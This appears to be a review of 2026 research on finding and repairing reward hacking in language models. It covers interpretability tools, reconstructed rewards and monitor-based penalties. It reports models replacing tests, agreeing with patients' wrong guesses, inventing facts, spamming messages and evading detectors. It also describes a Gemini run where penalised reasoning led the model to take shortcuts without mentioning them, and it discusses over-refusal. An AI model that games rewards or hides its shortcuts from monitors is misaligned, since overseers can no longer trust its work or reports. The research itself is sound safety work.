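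To edit the reward model, the researchers found the feature whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses in a safety dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores on safety-related data rose, while scores on unrelated data hardly changed. The formula predicts this, because changing a feature's weight doesn't affect responses in which the feature is inactive.

The edit shows that a developer can change one part of the reward without disturbing the rest, but not that the change would repair a language model. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so raising the scores of safe and unsafe responses equally would have no effect on training. Zhang and colleagues report how the scores shifted overall, but they don't train a language model on the edited reward in their main experiments.

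Making the score readable did not reduce its accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model based on Llama. When the researchers replaced the trained SAE with a random layer of the same size, the benchmark score fell to 68.4.

### Rebuilding a reward from behaviour

Sometimes a developer has a model that already hacks its reward but can't inspect the reward model that trained it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, estimate the reward by comparing the language model before and after training. They use the same result about reward training that Bhalla and colleagues used, solved for the reward:

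r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

π₀ is the model before training, π is the model afterwards, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Suppose β is 1, and training made one answer ten times as likely and another half as likely. Their rewards must then have differed by log 20, or about 3.

The researchers train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of five, with the other four coming from the original model. To do this well, the network has to give high scores to whatever qualities training added. In tests with five known reward models, the network's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. Models trained on the network's scores won 46% to 49% of comparisons with models trained on the real ones, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

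An SAE then splits the rebuilt score into features. To find the ones behind the hacking, the developer supplies about 100 to 500 examples of hacked responses and computes for each feature

H = (average contribution on hacked examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation

If a feature usually adds 0.3 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on hacked examples, its H is 3. The method flags features that raise the score on hacked examples and have an H above 2. Because H compares a feature's contribution with its usual average, the method doesn't flag a feature such as helpfulness, which adds a lot to the score of every good answer.

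For a model that wrote overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features, which covered verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that refused too often, it flagged 19, which covered refusal templates, hedging and stock safety phrases.

Beigi and colleagues tried four repairs. In three of them, they trained the model further on a changed reward that left out the flagged features, subtracted them as a penalty, or capped how much they could contribute. In the fourth, they had the model write several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest penalised score. The table compares these repairs with no repair and with a simple penalty on length.

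| Repair | Gap between proxy and true reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Drop flagged features | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalise flagged features | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Cap flagged features | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
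| Fine-tune on best answers | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The columns come from separate tests. The first column shows how far the training reward exceeded a reward that the researchers treated as the true goal, the second covers overlong answers, and the last two cover excessive refusals. The refusal result is the most useful to developers because the repair cut needless refusals by about two-thirds without making the model more likely to answer harmful requests. General capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's.

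The method needs examples of the hack, so someone must already have noticed it. Some flagged features may also be useful in other contexts. A global penalty on caveats discourages them in an answer about cooking pasta, where they are padding, but also in one about drug doses, where they may be essential. The rebuilt reward could also have loopholes, since the network learned it from the two existing models' responses and may misjudge the new kinds of response that further training produces.

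### Duplicate messages in Diplomacy

A simple rule in the environment can also make a reward fail. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) studies agents learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate before moving their armies. The environment gave the agent 0.2 points for every message it sent, presumably to encourage negotiation.

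The researchers analysed 1,800 game records from two training runs, one successful and one failed. Reading them by hand would have been impractical because a single record could contain about 50,000 words and word pieces. Instead, they ran the text through Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, and recorded the activity of about 262,000 SAE features. They looked for features that became more or less active as training progressed, and used a language model to group related features into hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour had changed.

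One group of features pointed to excessive and duplicate messages, and a text search confirmed the pattern. The agent was collecting the reward for sending messages without negotiating any more. It also began duplicating its diary entries, which earned no reward, so the habit had apparently spread beyond the rewarded behaviour. Another group of features showed the agent increasingly role-playing as Napoleon, probably because it started the game as France.

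This diagnosis suggests a direct repair, such as rewarding only messages that differ from earlier ones, or removing the reward for messages. The SAE helped find the problem, but counting duplicates is enough to check whether the repair worked.

Most findings were harder to use. The researchers tested whether each hypothesis helped readers distinguish text written early in training from text written later. For language-model readers, 90% of the grouped SAE features significantly improved accuracy, compared with 45% of single features and 21% of hypotheses from a language model that had summarised the games. For 25 human readers, who gave 277 answers, most of the summariser's hypotheses and some of the SAE's reduced accuracy. Yet people who train Diplomacy agents had rated the summariser's hypotheses the most helpful.

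The human readers saw only three short excerpts per hypothesis, so the study may underestimate what a developer could do with full records. The study is still a reason not to judge a tool by how interesting its findings look. Yan and colleagues also added ten of the best hypotheses to an untrained agent's instructions, which raised its average score by 14.2% over 20 games. Some of the findings therefore described useful strategy, though the agent benefited from them more clearly than the human readers did.

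### A cue that triggers a web search

*Spurious Tool Use* planted its shortcut in the training prompts, which let the researchers measure how strong a correlation has to be before an agent learns it. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for running code. In one group of experiments, the researchers added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index or an instruction to mark the final answer in a certain way.

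After training, the researchers gave the agent the same mathematics problems with and without the cue, a web-index tag. On school mathematics, the tag raised the number of searches per 100 problems from 0.9 to 40.1. Many answers were still correct because the agent could ignore the search results and solve the problem itself. A developer who checked only the answers could easily have missed the shortcut.

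The next table shows how the effect of the answer-marking cue depended on the share of its training examples that called for a search. The last two columns give the increase in searches, in percentage points, on harder problems and on school mathematics.

| Agreement between cue and search | Harder problems | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
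| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappeared as the agreement fell from 80% to 70%. Agents trained without any cue also showed differences of up to about 2 points, so the small increases in the last two rows are probably noise. If this threshold held elsewhere, a developer wouldn't have to balance the data perfectly. If 500 factual questions carried the cue, adding it to about 215 mathematics problems would lower the agreement to 70%.

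But developers shouldn't rely on that number, because it comes from one cue and one training run at each level, and training lasted only 30 steps. The agent might have learned the weaker correlations with more training.

Attaching programming cues, such as a notebook header, to the mathematics problems had little effect. The agent had improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had made almost no progress on mathematics, so it may not have learned to use the code tool well enough to associate it with a cue. On factual questions, the same cues raised searches by at most 3.5 points. An agent therefore seems to learn a shortcut only when it has learned to use the tool well and the cue's meaning fits that tool. Shortcut tests may be worth repeating as an agent improves, because an early test may find nothing.

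The repair changed the reward to penalize unnecessary tool calls. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, classified each call as necessary or unnecessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary one. Necessary calls earned nothing extra, since rewarding them could have encouraged the agent to make more calls. The effect of the cue fell to between 0 and 0.3 points in every test, and accuracy on mathematics did not decline. The main results for this repair cover only mathematics problems, where searching is almost never useful, so a developer should also check that the agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

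### OpenAI's goblins

Companies face the same kind of fault in production. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI investigated further when the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that goblins were about 78 times as common in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality as in others. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. OpenAI then took the model's responses from reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined.

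The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. According to OpenAI, a habit learned under one prompt can carry over to others, and the model's own outputs then spread it further. Developers had reused some of those outputs as fine-tuning examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

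OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The company had to add an instruction to its coding product to discourage these mentions. Correcting a reward does not clean the data that earlier models produced, so the data needs repair too. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair.

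The investigators could rely on comparing outputs, without looking inside the model, because the habit involved a fixed set of words that a computer could count. This method would be harder to apply to flattery or overconfidence, which can take many forms.

### Adding a detector to the reward

A developer who can't fix the reward or the environment can instead detect hacks during training and penalise them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests this in three environments where a small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to hack without prompting or preparation.

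| Environment | What earns reward | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Code that compiles and passes the tests | Replacing the tests |
| Medical chat | Matching a physician's answer, with half credit for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agreeing with the patient's wrong guess |
| Biographies | The number of facts, the share that are true, and overall quality | Inventing facts |

They ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds, which matters because hacking appeared at different times in different runs. As detectors, they used a probe on the model's activations and a larger language model that judged the responses.

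Models can learn to evade a detector they are trained against. In the coding environment, most runs still ended in hacking when the researchers simply penalised whatever the probe or the judge flagged. A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Four language-model judges scored about the same beforehand, but the more capable ones remained more effective. The model solved 19.4% of problems when trained against the strongest judge, compared with 12.7% for the standard judge.

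To separate accuracy from robustness, the researchers simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate matched or beat real ones of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. A developer choosing between two detectors should therefore consider the kinds of mistakes each one makes as well as how many.

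A short calculation shows how accurate a detector with random errors has to be. Let a be its accuracy and s the share of problems the model can solve honestly. Code earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, and the detector's penalty is 3. The average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

With a 90% accurate detector and a 35% success rate, hacking earns a reward of 0.8 and honest attempts earn 1.25, as Wong and colleagues also calculate. The two rewards are equal when a = 1 − s/2, where a is the detector's accuracy and s is the model's success rate. At a 35% success rate, honest attempts therefore earn a higher reward only if the detector is more than 82.5% accurate. That threshold rises to 90% at a 20% success rate and falls to about 76% at 49%.

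### Easier problems and other design choices

According to the formula, easier problems should reduce hacking, and the experiments support this. When the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, all ten runs without a detector ended in hacking. When the researchers mixed in enough easier problems to raise the starting success rate to 49%, six of ten runs did. With so few runs, that difference alone could be due to chance. But hacking also began about 70 steps later on average, a statistically significant delay, and training twice as long on the easier set changed the results only slightly.

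Choosing the size of the penalty is harder. Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. Larger ones suppressed it more often but also gave the model more reason to satisfy the detector instead of solving the problem. With the largest penalty, scaled to the detector's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers. Dropping responses flagged by probes from training was safer than penalising them, though some runs still ended in hacking. Dropping responses flagged by judges gave no benefit.

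A detector trained on actual examples of the hack worked better than one trained on related data. The researchers trained a probe on hacked responses from three earlier runs, and it suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. But the probe became less reliable in the new runs even though hacking stayed rare, so researchers can't conclude from a low rate of hacking that the probe still works.

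Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the threshold for flagging a response and added easier problems. They also used a stronger judge or, if the detector was a probe, dropped flagged responses.

In the medical chat, the redesigned probe and judge each reduced sycophantic answers by more than 22 percentage points compared with using no detector, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge didn't lower it. In the biographies, the redesigned judge reduced hallucination by 86 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had detected 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning. Using easier problems and dropping responses slightly weakened the biography probe, so these choices don't help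 in every setting.

The study used one small model that answered without written reasoning, and the researchers knew every loophole in advance. They recommend using detectors to supplement careful environment design, not replace it.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many larger models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for signs of hacking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

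A developer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the repair was working. In effect, the penalty had made omitting the admission a shortcut to a higher reward. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This was an accident in one company's training run, not a planned experiment with repeated runs, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. The direction of the change is unsurprising, though, because the training penalised evidence of a shortcut as well as the shortcut itself. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalising the reasoning also made it less informative.

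### Should interpretability be part of training?

Researchers disagree about whether to use interpretability tools to reward or penalize models during training, or only for diagnosis and independent checks. Using a tool in training can prevent a fault that the developer would otherwise only observe. But a model trained on the tool's output may stop showing the signs the tool relies on, in which case the developer loses a way to check whether the fault remains.

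The best evidence for using the tools in training is that they have worked in several cases. Reward shaping with a concept vector made models trained on preference data refuse harmful requests more often. Penalising the features that IR3 flagged cut needless refusals from 23.4% to 8.2%, and well-designed detectors returned sycophancy in the medical chat to its normal level. In each case, success was measured independently of the tool, for example with public safety tests or known correct answers.

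The main counterevidence is the Gemini run and the failure of the simpler detectors in the coding environment. Keeping a second detector out of training does not fully solve the problem. In some coding runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 percentage points, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34. All four were language models with the same instructions, so they probably shared weaknesses. An independent check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, for example by running the code against hidden tests.

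The risk that a model learns to evade an interpretability tool depends on how developers use the tool in training. If they use an SAE to discover that an environment rewards duplicate messages, and then change that rule, the SAE's output is never part of the model's reward. Filtering a fixed dataset with a concept vector puts some pressure on the model to evade detection, but the model can't produce new examples that the filter would miss. A live penalty in reinforcement learning applies the most pressure, because the model can adjust to the detector at every step. Developers should therefore look first for a cause they can remove, and use a live penalty only when they have another way to measure the hacking.

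Protecting these tools may also become more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic is putting more work into them partly because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If this continues, developers will depend more on reading activations, and training that made activations misleading would do more damage than it would today.

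The tools have limits even when nobody trains against them. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text has been more successful and now supports monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also find it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the most important failures that behavioural tests miss. For now, a developer who finds a suspected cause of reward hacking inside a model should confirm it by changing the reward or the environment, retraining, and measuring the behaviour directly.
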